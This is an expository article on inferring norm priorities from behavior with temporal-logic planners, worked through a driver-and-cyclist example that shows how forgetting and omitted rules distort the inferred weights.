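# Inferring norm priorities from behavior with a wrong model of the demonstrator

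## How priorities are inferred from a demonstrator who breaks as little as possible

Inferring norm priorities from behavior means working out which rules matter more to someone from what they do when rules conflict. For example, a driver overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road may have to either leave too little room or cross a solid line. An onlooker can learn something from the driver's choice about how the driver ranks the two rules. A program can learn this too and apply it to conflicts it has never observed. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function (a numerical statement of what an agent wants) from what the agent does.

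Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, gives two reasons for learning norms instead of programming them in. People may have too many norms to write down in advance, and norms vary between cultures and over time. Learning is harder when norms conflict, because even a learner that knows every norm still needs a way to decide what to do, and the behavior it learns from may be a compromise between norms that could not all be satisfied.

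Besides priorities, behavior depends on which rules the person has in mind, what they believe about the road, and how far ahead they think. To infer priorities from choices, the learner therefore needs a demonstrator model, an assumption about how the norms and priorities of the demonstrator (the person or agent it watches) produce behavior. A natural starting assumption is that the demonstrator plans correctly and breaks the rules as little as possible, with important rules counting for more. If the demonstrator chooses in some other way, the model is misspecified, and the inferred priorities can be wrong no matter how much behavior the learner has seen.

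### Norms as formulas

A machine can only work with norms that it can check against a sequence of events. One common way to write such norms is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to propositional logic. G φ means φ holds now and at every later step. F φ means φ holds at some step, now or later. X φ means φ holds at the next step, and φ U ψ means φ holds until ψ does.

The rule against crossing a solid line becomes G ¬acrossLine, which means that at every step the car is not across the line. The rule that borrowers return their books becomes G (borrowed → F returned), which means that whenever a book is on loan, it is returned at that step or a later one. A car breaks the first rule as soon as it is across the line, but a book still on loan on any given day could be returned later. For this reason planners translate each formula into an automaton, a machine that changes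 state as events occur to track what the norm still requires.

A norm conflict is a situation in which no available course of action satisfies every norm. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) point out that in standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, two conflicting obligations imply that everything is obligatory. A planner that maximizes the probability of satisfying all the norms also has no basis for choosing a policy, because that probability is zero for every policy. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the agent break norms but penalize it for doing so.

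### The keep-or-suspend planner

In their planner, a norm consists of a formula and a weight w, greater than zero, that measures how bad it is to break the norm for one time step. The planner models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

1. The planner translates every norm into its automaton.
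2. At each time step the agent picks an ordinary action, such as moving north, and for every norm it also picks "keep" or "suspend". Keeping a norm is free, and its automaton moves on according to events. Suspending a norm costs w, and its automaton stays where it was, as though that time step had not happened.
3. A cost that falls t steps in the future shrinks by the factor γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The sum of these shrunken costs over all norms and all steps is the violation cost.
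4. The planner merges the world and the automata into one larger decision process and computes, for every state of it, the actions with the lowest expected violation cost.
5. While acting, the agent revisits its earlier keep-or-suspend decisions in the light of what has happened since, and settles on the reading of its own history that leaves the lowest total cost.

Written out, the violation cost of a course of events is

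Σ over steps t of γ^t × (sum of the weights of the norms suspended at step t).

Kasenberg gives an equivalent description in which one deletes time steps from a history until what remains satisfies the norm. The violation cost for that norm is its weight times the discounted size of the smallest deletion that works. If a car is across the line only at steps 3 and 4, deleting those two steps is enough, and the cost is w(γ³ + γ⁴).

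Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the method's time and memory requirements grow exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm can be kept or suspended, so four norms already give 2⁴ = 16 combinations for every ordinary action.

They tested the planner on a simulated vacuum robot that shares two rooms with a human. The robot has four norms, and γ is 0.99. The last column below follows from the weights, since suspending a norm of weight w at every step forever gives a total discounted penalty of w/(1 − γ).

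| Norm | Formula | Weight | Cost of suspending it forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 | 100 |
| Avoid damage to itself | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 | 20,000 |
| Let no human come to harm | for every x: G (human(x) → ¬injured(x)) | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Do not interrupt people | for every h: G (human(h) → (¬talk U ¬talking(h))) | 5 | 500 |

The cleaning norm alone already creates a conflict for the robot, because the human keeps making messes and the robot's battery runs down. The planner has the robot stop occasionally to recharge, suspending the norm briefly to avoid suspending it permanently.

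The robot next encounters a puddle that would damage it if vacuumed but dries up in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 and vacuuming carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. Broken glass stays on the floor and can injure the human, who changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step. Leaving the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up and accepts the penalty of 200 for damaging itself.

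In the last scenario, the robot can warn the human about the glass but may interrupt a phone call. Reaching the human takes one step, and the call is still going on with probability 0.8, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot warns the human and does not vacuum.

This last result depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. With γ at 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass forever is 200 instead of 100, the total rises to about 204, and a robot with the same weights vacuums. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. Their four scenarios are a proof of concept. They set the weights by hand and judged success by whether the behavior looked reasonable to them.

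### Rankings instead of weights

Weights set how much of one violation is as bad as a given amount of another. With the robot's weights, a 0.5% chance of injuring someone carries the same penalty as one certain step of damage to the robot (40,000 × 0.005 = 200). Designers who do not want to commit to such equivalences can rank the norms strictly. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a system of this kind for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The rulebook orders the rules by priority but may leave some pairs unordered. If it ranks all the rules in a single line, it compares outcomes by the top rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties.

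In one of their examples, a car approaches an obstacle and can either stay in its lane and pass too close, or keep its distance and cross the lane boundary. If the rulebook doesn't rank clearance against lane keeping, neither path counts as better. If clearance ranks higher, the car crosses the boundary, and if lane keeping ranks higher, it stays in its lane. An observer who trusts this model and sees the car choose once, without error, learns which rule ranks higher, which is all there is to learn about that pair. If the rules had weights instead, the observer would also need to learn how much of one violation is worth how much of the other.

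Engineers use both kinds of planner. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) built a controller that first tries to satisfy every rule, including "stay in lane" and clearance from other road users. If it can't, it relaxes rules according to their priority. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) report that weighting is still the most common way to prioritize in motion planning, though weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret. Their own planner ranks 12 driving rules strictly. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL but also measures how much a trajectory breaks a rule.

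Their planner turns the ranking back into weights. It sorts each rule's violations into a limited number of levels and weights the rule by a power of two larger than the highest total the lower-ranked rules can reach. In their running example, avoiding collisions has one level of violation, making progress has six and staying in lane has three, so the weights are 32, 4 and 1. The worst possible violations of the two lower rules total 6 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision. On 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, the planner took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimizes the rules one after another, took 4.9 seconds when it worked and found no feasible solution in 51.3% of the scenarios.

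*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar device in a benchmark for self-driving systems with 19 rules, among them clearance from cyclists and staying on the correct side of the road. The error measure it adopts gives a rule with m rules below it the weight 2^m. So as long as violations have an upper limit, a strict ranking can be written as a set of widely spaced weights, and a method that infers weights also covers rankings. The vacuum robot's weights amount to a strict ranking only in part. At γ = 0.99, rooms that stay dirty forever add up to a penalty of 100, so the robot never accepts a step of damage for the sake of cleanliness alone. But it would accept one to prevent endless interruptions, which add up to 500.

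### From behavior back to weights

The planner takes weights and produces behavior. A learner can work backward, looking for the weights under which the planner would have behaved as the demonstrator did. People do this informally. For instance, Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and interpret this as passenger comfort taking priority over staying on the correct side of the road.

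Kasenberg describes an algorithm for inferring priorities, called inverse norm conflict resolution. Given a list of norms and a record of behavior, it adjusts the norms' weights by gradient descent until the best policy under those weights is as close as possible to the observed one. Closeness is measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Kasenberg and Scheutz had earlier used violation cost to find the norms themselves. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), they searched for simple formulas that the observed agent breaks less than an agent acting at random would. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) learned the weights inside temporal logic formulas from comparisons, rankings or demonstrations, and tested the method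 on robot navigation and real Formula 1 data.

Nobody picks the cheapest option every time, so the learner needs a rule that allows for mistakes. The usual one makes an option exponentially less likely as its cost rises:

P(option) ∝ exp(−β × violation cost of the option).

The number β is the choice precision. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows, the option with the lowest violation cost takes nearly all the probability. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that many kinds of human feedback fit this formula, from full demonstrations to switching a robot off. Their version uses reward in place of negative violation cost. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from people's judgments of model outputs, describes this as still the standard model. It also notes that a fixed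 β treats every departure from the best choice as uniform noise, so it cannot account for systematic bias.

With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (cost of B − cost of A))).

Only the difference in cost between the options affects the choice, which limits what a learner can infer from it. Suppose a driver with very high β crosses the line when the alternative is to pass a cyclist too closely. The learner can conclude that the clearance rule weighs at least as much as the line rule, but not how much more, since weights of 400 and 2 fit the choice as well as 4 and 2. Jeon and colleagues describe a comparison as a plane that cuts the space of possible reward functions in half, leaving every function on the side consistent with the choice still possible. A single crossing does not determine the gap between the weights at a lower β either, because the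 probability of crossing keeps rising as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

Further conflicts with different stakes narrow the range. If the driver crosses the line when crossing takes one time step, but squeezes past when crossing would take three, then, ignoring discounting, the clearance rule weighs between one and three times as much as the line rule.

A choice between options gives no information about what they have in common. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can reach its goal by going either over a rug or around it. A person's choice between the two paths gives information about the rug but not about the goal. Similarly, if the driver would break the speed limit in both maneuvers, choosing between them gives no information about the speed limit.

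Ordinary good behavior is uninformative for a related reason. On an empty road a careful driver keeps the line rule and the clearance rule at no cost. A driver with weights of 4 and 2 and a driver with weights of 2 and 4 look exactly alike there. Their behavior comes apart only where keeping one rule means breaking the other. (Strictly, this holds for a demonstrator who makes no mistakes. Under the formula with β = 1, a driver with a line weight of 2 who can either stay in lane or cross for no reason would cross 12% of the time, and a learner could read the weight off that frequency. It would then be relying entirely on the formula being right about why people slip.)

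Importance ratings are a poor substitute for observing responses to value conflicts, at least for language models. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares how ten models rate values on an abstract questionnaire with how they answer when a scenario sets values against each other. The order of priorities changed in the conflicts, where abstract, system-oriented values tended to rank lower and practical values tied to persons and relationships tended to rank higher.

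### The driver and the cyclist, in numbers

In a small example, a driver comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid center line and must pass in one of two ways. Passing within the lane brings the car too close to the cyclist and breaks the clearance rule, whose true weight for this driver is 4. Swinging out across the line breaks the line rule, whose true weight is 2. Each maneuver takes one time step, so discounting has no effect. The parameter β is 1.

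The driver crosses the line with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 2))) = 0.88 and squeezes past the cyclist with probability 0.12.

The learner infers the difference between the weights from the 88% crossing rate. The odds of crossing are 0.88 to 0.12, or about 7.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. Dividing by β = 1 gives a difference of 2, which is correct. The precision of this estimate depends on the amount of data. With 88 crossings in 100 encounters, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.4 to 2.6.

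A learner can infer only the difference between the two weights from these encounters. A clearance weight of 4 and a line weight of 2 predict that the driver crosses 88% of the time, but so do weights of 3 and 1, or 12 and 10. These pairs give very different predictions in other situations. If the group of cyclists is longer, crossing may take two steps while the close pass still counts as one. The true driver's penalty for crossing is then 2 × 2 = 4, the same as for passing too close, so the driver crosses half the time. Weights of 3 and 1 would predict 73%, and weights of 12 and 10 about 0.03%. A learner that also observes the 50% has two equations: the clearance weight exceeds the line weight by 2, and it equals twice the line weight. Solving them gives weights of 4 and 2.

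That solution still depends on the value of β. Weights of 2 and 1 with β = 2 predict the same behavior as that solution on every road, because β and the weights only appear multiplied together. A learner that doesn't know β from another source can therefore infer the ratio of the weights but not their absolute size. The ratio is mostly what matters for priorities.

### What the inference takes for granted

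The learner gets the right answer here because the driver exactly matches the formula's description of a demonstrator. This match depends on four assumptions, each of which can fail.

Kasenberg and Scheutz assume the demonstrator holds every norm on the list, so they give each norm a weight above zero. Their model therefore treats every crossing of the line as a violation the driver wanted to avoid but accepted, though real drivers may ignore the line altogether.

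The learner assumes that only the listed norms matter. Its violation cost includes nothing else, so it attributes the whole gap between 88% and an even split to the clearance and line norms. But the driver may be following a norm that is missing from the list or specified incorrectly.

The planner needs the probability of every consequence of every action, and Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that an agent rarely has this in practice. Inferring priorities from someone else's behavior also requires that the demonstrator used the same probabilities and saw the same options as the learner. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody lists the options in a demonstration, so the learner has to guess what else the person could have done.

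The inference assumes that the demonstrator looks far enough ahead. The violation cost covers the entire future, with the same discount factor γ for learner and demonstrator. A demonstrator who plans only a few steps ahead leaves out costs that the learner counts. In the earlier example of the vacuum robot and the broken glass, changing γ alone was enough to reverse a decision.

The likelihood has no term for any of these failures. A learner that fits the formula to behavior can adjust only the weights, and β if it estimates that too, so any failure that occurs affects the inferred priorities.

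## Rules the demonstrator ignores

When a driver passes too close to a cyclist, the pass can look the same to an onlooker whatever the reason for it. The driver may never have held the rule about leaving clearance, may hold it but have been thinking about the next junction, or may have had it in mind and decided that not crossing the solid line mattered more.

Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, which chooses whether to keep or suspend a rule, fits only the driver who weighed the two rules. It doesn't fit a driver who never held the clearance rule, because that driver had no such rule to suspend. It also doesn't fit a driver who forgot the rule, because that driver still held it but made no decision about it.

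A rule the driver never held causes little trouble, because a weight of zero describes it exactly. With the line weight of 2 and the β of 1 from the running example, a driver with no clearance rule crosses the line in 12% of encounters. A learner that knows the line weight can infer from the 12% that the clearance weight is 2 lower, which makes it 0. Kasenberg and Scheutz require weights above zero, but a weight of 0.01 predicts nearly the same behavior. A sizeable minimum weight would distort the estimates. With a minimum of 1 on the clearance weight, a learner that also estimates the line weight would have to raise it from 2 to 3 to explain the same 12%. A clearance weight of zero describes this driver accurately, though an engineer may not want a self-driving car to copy it.

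### What forgetting does to the ranking

Now suppose the driver does hold the clearance rule, with the weight of 4 it had before, but forgets it in a share q of encounters. When they remember, they cross the line 88% of the time. When they forget, only the line rule counts and they cross 12% of the time, like the driver who never held the rule. Over many encounters,

P(cross) = (1 − q) × 0.88 + q × 0.12.

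At q = 0.6 this comes to 42%, or odds of 0.74 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is about −0.31, so the learner infers that clearance weighs 0.31 less than the line, when it actually weighs 2 more. If the learner knows that the line weight is 2, it estimates the clearance weight at about 1.7.

| Share of encounters in which the driver forgets (q) | Crosses the line | Inferred difference (clearance − line) | Inferred clearance weight |
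|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.42 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 42% | −0.31 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 27% | −0.99 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 12% | −2.00 | 0 |

The inferred ranking reverses once q exceeds one half. The threshold is exactly one half because the driver prefers crossing when they remember as strongly as they prefer staying in lane when they forget (differences of 2 and −2). Caring more about cyclists would raise the threshold only slightly. Even if the clearance weight were so large that the driver crossed every time they remembered, they would appear to rank the line higher once q passed about 0.57.

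More data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. After 1,000 encounters, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.43 to −0.18, which excludes both the true value and zero. Estimating β doesn't help, because a positive β can change the size of the difference but not its sign.

The error grows when a planner uses the weights. A minimum-violation planner with weights of 1.7 and 2 squeezes past the cyclist every time, because doing so breaks the rule with the lower weight. The forgetful driver squeezes past in 58% of encounters, and in only 12% of those where they remember the rule.

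A learner can make the same mistake even when no driver forgets anything. If 60% of drivers have never held the clearance rule and the other 40% always remember it, the pooled crossing rate is again 42%. Fitting each driver separately gives the correct clearance weights, 0 for the first group and 4 for the second, but fitting them all together gives 1.7, which is wrong for every driver. The learner therefore avoids the mistake only if it can identify which driver produced each piece of behavior.

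### Telling forgetting from a low weight

On the narrow road, a driver who gives the rule against crossing the line a weight of 4 but forgets it in 60% of encounters crosses 42% of the time, and so does a driver who gives it a weight of 1.7 and always remembers it. Their crossing rates differ on other roads, such as one where the lane is wide enough to give the cyclist full clearance without touching the line, so obeying the rule requires no trade-off.

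The driver with the low weight breaks the rule there in 1 / (1 + exp(1.69)), or about 16%, of passes. The forgetful driver breaks it in only 1.8% of passes when they remember it. When they forget it, neither option carries a penalty, so under the formula they choose at random and break the rule 50% of the time. Their overall rate is 0.4 × 1.8% + 0.6 × 50%, or about 31%.

The calculation assumes that β = 1, that the learner already knows the line weight, and that the driver is equally likely to pass close or steer wide when they have no reason to prefer either. The last assumption is the weakest, because a driver who isn't thinking about clearance may still steer wide out of habit. If they passed too close in fewer than about a quarter of the encounters where they forgot about clearance, their overall rate of passing too close would fall below 16% and the comparison would lead to the wrong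 conclusion.

Raising the stakes lets us compare the drivers without the coin flip. Suppose the cyclists ride in a longer group, so that a close pass breaks the clearance rule for two time steps while crossing the line still takes one. The driver with the low weight now compares a cost of about 3.4 for passing close with a cost of 2 for crossing, and crosses 80% of the time. The forgetful driver crosses nearly always when they remember the rule and 12% of the time when they forget it, or 47% of the time overall. Raising the stakes further can't increase that rate, because it doesn't affect the choices they make when they forget the rule.

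| Driver | Crosses on the narrow road | Crosses when a close pass takes two steps | Passes too close on the wide road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always remembers, weight 4 | 88% | 99.8% | 2% |
| Forgets in 60% of encounters, weight 4 | 42% | 47% | 31% |
| Always remembers, weight 1.7 | 42% | 80% | 16% |
| Never held the rule | 12% | 12% | 50% |

### How often people break rules that are cheap to follow

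Turn signals are a good test because using one takes only a flick of the finger. In *Turn Signal Usage Rate Results* (2012), observers watched drivers without their knowledge and recorded whether they signaled when the observers judged that a maneuver required it. The study covered about 12,000 vehicles over 23 months, according to Safety+Health's *Study links failure to use turn signals to distracted driving*. Drivers failed to signal in nearly half of lane changes and a quarter of turns.

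These figures show that violations are common where obeying takes almost no effort, but they don't explain why. In an insurer's survey reported by Claims Journal (2006), about 57% of drivers admitted not signaling when they change lanes. Of those, 42% said they don't have enough time and 23% called themselves lazy, which seems more like giving the rule a low weight than forgetting it. Yet only 11% said that signaling isn't important. People also can't easily report the times when a rule never crossed their minds.

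Recent studies have measured compliance with the clearance rule, but none isolates passes in which the driver could have left more room without any drawback. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (Padmanaban, Moustafa and Feng, 2026) comes closest. It reports data from an instrumented bicycle ridden through Ann Arbor, Michigan, on a route with bicycle lanes and two traffic lanes in each direction, so drivers often had room to move over. Of 96 passes measured by an ultrasonic sensor, 32 were closer than 5 feet, the legal minimum in several US jurisdictions, and the closest was within 2.9 feet.

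One third is probably too high an estimate for all passes, because the sensor measured only vehicles within its range. The cameras recorded 315 passes. If the 219 vehicles the sensor didn't measure were all farther away, about 10% of drivers came too close. But many of those 219 may already have been in the far lane, in which case their distance wouldn't show whether their drivers had the rule in mind.

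Fian, Hauger and colleagues (2025), in *A Sensor-Based and GIS-Linked Analysis of Road Characteristics Influencing Lateral Passing Distance*, analyzed a much larger sample of 11,399 passes recorded by volunteer cyclists in Austria. Drivers left the required 1.5 meters in about 40% of urban passes and the required 2 meters in about 19% of rural ones. Treating all the other passes as deliberate rule-breaking would overstate it, since the recordings begin in July 2021 and the distances became law only in March 2023. Fian and colleagues couldn't separate passes with oncoming traffic from passes without it, but they found that passing distances were only slightly larger where lanes were wider. If a shortage of space were the main reason for close passes, wider lanes should have increased the distances more.

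How hard a rule is to follow does matter to some extent. *Driver Behavior When Overtaking Cyclists Riding in Different Group Configurations* reports that on two-lane rural roads, drivers left less than 1.5 meters in 20% of passes when the cyclist rode alone and in 29% when a group rode two abreast, which forces a driver to move farther over. A minimum-violation planner would show the same pattern. The 20% for a lone cyclist could arise because drivers give the rule a low weight, forget it, or don't hold it.

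A study of painted cycle lanes gives a reason to suspect attention in particular. Drivers passed closer where a painted lane gave the cyclist a separate space. In Cycling Weekly's *Painted cycle lanes result in more close-passes by drivers, study finds*, Dr Beck, one of the study's researchers, says that a driver who shares a lane with a cyclist has to perform an overtaking maneuver. Drivers don't have to do this when there is a painted lane, so they feel "less of a conscious requirement" to leave extra room.

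If Beck is right, q depends on the road as well as the driver. It is higher on easy roads, where nothing prompts the driver to think about clearance, and lower in conflicts. This would make priorities inferred from conflicts more reliable, but it would complicate any correction that uses a q estimated in other situations. Suppose a driver forgets about clearance in 60% of encounters on wide roads but only 20% on narrow ones. They would then cross the line in 73% of conflicts. A learner that assumed 60% everywhere could not explain this with any clearance weight, because a driver who forgot that often would cross in at most 47% of conflicts.

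Experiments also count against the idea that people simply compare a rule's weight with what they lose by obeying. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the baseline versions, 55–70% of participants followed an arbitrary rule even though obeying left them worse off. Yet drivers don't signal in nearly half of lane changes, even though signalling is free and prevents crashes. One difference is that the experimenter has just told participants the rule, whereas drivers have to remember to signal without a prompt.

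### Methods that treat every demonstration as correct

The weight-fitting learner at least allows for mistakes, but many recent methods for learning rules from behavior assume that every demonstration obeys the rules. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains that, under this assumption, a constraint must forbid any behavior that an expert avoided even though it would have earned a higher reward.

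Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) automate this reasoning for robots in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their method learns how the robot moves, generates variations on each demonstration that would have earned more reward, and treats those variations as forbidden. It treats anything the expert did as permitted and, during training, penalizes a learned constraint that would rule it out. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) similarly counts an action as safe if it falls within the distribution of the experts' behavior.

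On the wide road, this reasoning works well for a driver who never passes close. Passing close would save a little steering, so when the driver avoids it anyway, the method infers that a rule forbids it. But once the data include the forgetful driver's close passes, the method has to count close passes as allowed.

The effect is starkest in *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025), which learns temporal logic formulas much like the norms in this example. It scores a candidate rule by the share of the learner's own trial runs that break it, but sets the score to zero if any expert demonstration breaks it too, so a single lapse eliminates the rule. The forgetful driver would get through ten passes on the wide road without a lapse only about 2.5% of the time. Even the driver who always remembers would get through 100 passes without a lapse only 16% of the time, given the slips that β = 1 implies. An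 experimenter can discard bad demonstrations in a task like the one in *ILCL*, where a robot inserts a peg into a shallow hole, but nobody can do that for ordinary traffic without already knowing the rules.

Such a method does even worse when rules conflict. On the narrow road, every pass breaks either the line rule or the clearance rule, so if a driver sometimes breaks one and sometimes the other, the method eliminates both. It therefore can't learn priorities from conflicts, which are the situations that reveal them.

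Methods built for real driving data are more gradual but make the same assumption. In *FLoRA*, Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025) learn rules and thresholds from human driving, and define their training data as containing only correct demonstrations. Their algorithm keeps tightening each threshold, for instance by raising the required safe distance from 1 meter toward 2, while the data counteract any rule that would lower the demonstrations' scores. They argue that rules that matter will survive this process because the demonstrations consistently reinforce them.

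The argument holds for rules that drivers follow. In simulation, the learned rules scored 0.92 overall, compared with 0.90 for rules written by experts, and the learned limits on acceleration were close to those from a separate user study. If drivers ignore a rule in a third of passes, the data support it less consistently, and its learned threshold would probably drift toward the distance that drivers actually leave. The method also learned a rule that permits speeding while overtaking. This may be a genuine exception to the speed limit or just a common lapse, and the method can't distinguish the two because it treats all of its data as correct.

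The assumption can also cause an evaluation to miss the error. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates from recorded trajectories how likely each movement is for a human driver, and requires a planner to stick to the likely ones. It reports a violation rate of 0.0% for these soft constraints. But a violation here is a movement that is unlikely under the learned model, so if most drivers in the data passed cyclists too closely, a planner that did the same would also score 0.0%.

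Some methods do tolerate mistakes. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, observe that existing approaches typically assume either correct demonstrations or ones with some wrong labels. When some labels may be wrong, the learner gets examples of good and bad behavior and looks for the shortest formula that misclassifies no more than a set share of them. A close pass labeled as good driving is one such wrong label. But if all the examples were the forgetful driver's passes, the tolerated share would have to be about 31% to keep the clearance rule on the wide road. A tolerance that high also admits other formulas that misclassify nearly a third of the examples.

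Fahim and colleagues address a different problem, errors in the recording. Their learner may alter up to a fixed number of details in each recorded sequence and needs only one altered version to satisfy the formula. This could allow it to keep a rule despite a brief lapse, since changing "too close" to "far enough" for one time step would make the sequence compliant. But the learner would be treating an accurate record of a forgetful driver as a sensor error, and it would treat a deliberate violation of the same length the same way.

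### Is an ignored rule an unimportant one?

One could object that 1.7 is a fair measure of how much the driver cares about cyclists, so there is no error to correct. On this view, a driver who leaves out the clearance rule in 60% of encounters doesn't care much about cyclists, whatever they may say. Forgetting isn't random, because people remember what matters to them, and few drivers forget to stop for a child in the road. Saying that the driver "really" has a weight of 4 credits them with a priority that seldom governs what they do.

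As the objection says, attention and importance go together to some degree, and a learner that only has to predict this driver on this narrow road can use a weight of 1.7 without losing accuracy. The same weight gives wrong predictions on other roads because one number can't represent both how much a rule matters and how often the driver thinks of it. It predicts crossing 80% of the time where the forgetful driver crosses 47% of the time, and half as many close passes as the driver makes on the wide road.

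Many people also act against their own considered judgments. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety surveyed 2,699 licensed US drivers about their attitudes and their driving in the previous 30 days for its *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (2026). Of these drivers, 93% considered texting or emailing while driving very or extremely dangerous, and 28% had done it. For drowsy driving, the figures were 95% and 20%. These groups must overlap, so at least 21% of drivers considered texting or emailing at the wheel very or extremely dangerous and had still done it, and at least 15% had done the same with drowsy driving.

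The survey shows that inferring priorities from behavior and asking for them would give different answers for a substantial share of drivers, so a learner's designers have to choose which kind of priorities it should learn. It doesn't show that these drivers forgot. Someone who answers a message at the wheel may know exactly what they are doing and give in to temptation, and staying off the road when tired can be difficult. People's stated judgments can also be self-flattering, and 78% of the same drivers believed that they drove more safely than others.

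For a car that drives on someone's behalf, the considered judgment is the better target. The driver's lapses come from limits on human attention that the car doesn't share, and few people would want it to reproduce those lapses. Chang and colleagues move toward this target in their driving benchmark. They start with an expert's ranking of rules and swap the priorities of two groups of rules whenever the swap brings the ranking closer to a set of human preference labels. A person comparing two maneuvers at leisure is less likely than a driver in traffic to overlook the cyclist, but also doesn't feel the hurry that made the close pass tempting.

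A reminder would show more directly whether an individual driver forgets the rule or remembers it and gives it a weight of 1.7. If a dashboard light signaled every cyclist ahead, the driver who forgets would cross the line in 88% of narrow-road encounters instead of 42%, while the driver who remembers would stay at 42%.

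## Rules the learner has left out or written down wrongly

Drivers also follow rules that the learner doesn't know about, and a dashboard light can only remind them of rules that someone has listed. For example, a driver may pass close to a cyclist because crossing the line would force an oncoming car to brake. If the learner's list contains only the clearance rule and the line rule, the learner has to explain this choice through the weights of those two rules.

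Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias. An analysis that leaves out a cause attributes its effect to whichever included factors tend to occur with it. For linear models, *Long Story Short* (2021) defines the bias as the difference between a coefficient's estimate in a "short" regression on the observed variables alone and its estimate in a "long" regression that adds the unobserved ones. In the driving example, the short version contains the learner's two rules and the long version every rule the driver follows.

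### Where the weight of a hidden rule goes

Let v be the number of time steps for which a maneuver breaks a rule, and w the rule's weight. Suppose that breaking the line rule always breaks the hidden rule too, r times as much, so that v(hidden) = r × v(line). The driver's violation cost is then

w(clearance) × v(clearance) + w(line) × v(line) + w(hidden) × r × v(line)

= w(clearance) × v(clearance) + [w(line) + r × w(hidden)] × v(line).

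The learner's formula has the same form as the second line, with a single number multiplying v(line). The inferred line weight is therefore the true line weight plus r times the hidden weight. A hidden rule against frightening cyclists would add to the clearance weight in the same way, because a close pass breaks both rules.

The driver in the running example has a clearance weight of 4 and a line weight of 2. Suppose the driver also has a rule against making oncoming drivers brake, with a weight of 3, and the learner has left this rule out. The rule has no effect on an empty road, where the driver still crosses the line 88% of the time. On a busy road, where crossing always makes someone brake for one time step, the total penalty is 2 + 3 = 5 for crossing and 4 for squeezing past, so the driver crosses with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 5))) = 0.27.

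A learner that has watched only busy roads infers that clearance weighs 1 less than the line, when it actually weighs 2 more. If it knows that the clearance weight is 4, it infers a line weight of 5. These weights predict every choice on busy roads exactly. Longer groups of cyclists don't expose the error as long as each extra step across the line also means an extra step of braking.

On an empty road, a minimum-violation planner with weights of 4 and 5 squeezes past every cyclist, even though crossing into the oncoming lane would make nobody brake. But the driver squeezes past in only 12% of encounters.

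The planner also goes wrong where there is no line to cross. A driver who waits at a side road for a large enough gap is following the hidden rule. The planner applies no penalty for pulling out in front of someone, because the learner assigned the weight of 3 to the line rule instead.

### When the two rules coincide only some of the time

The derivation assumes that r is the same in every encounter. If the learner watches both kinds of road and doesn't distinguish them, the result is approximate. The last column below shows the formula's result with r set to the share of busy roads, which is how often crossing would make someone brake.

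| Share of encounters on busy roads | Crosses the line | Inferred difference (clearance − line) | Difference according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 42% | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 27% | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The mismatch arises because the learner averages crossing rates, and the choice formula makes those rates a nonlinear function of the weights. With half the data from each kind of road, the rates of 88% and 27% average 57%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.30, whereas the two differences, 2 and −1, average 0.50.

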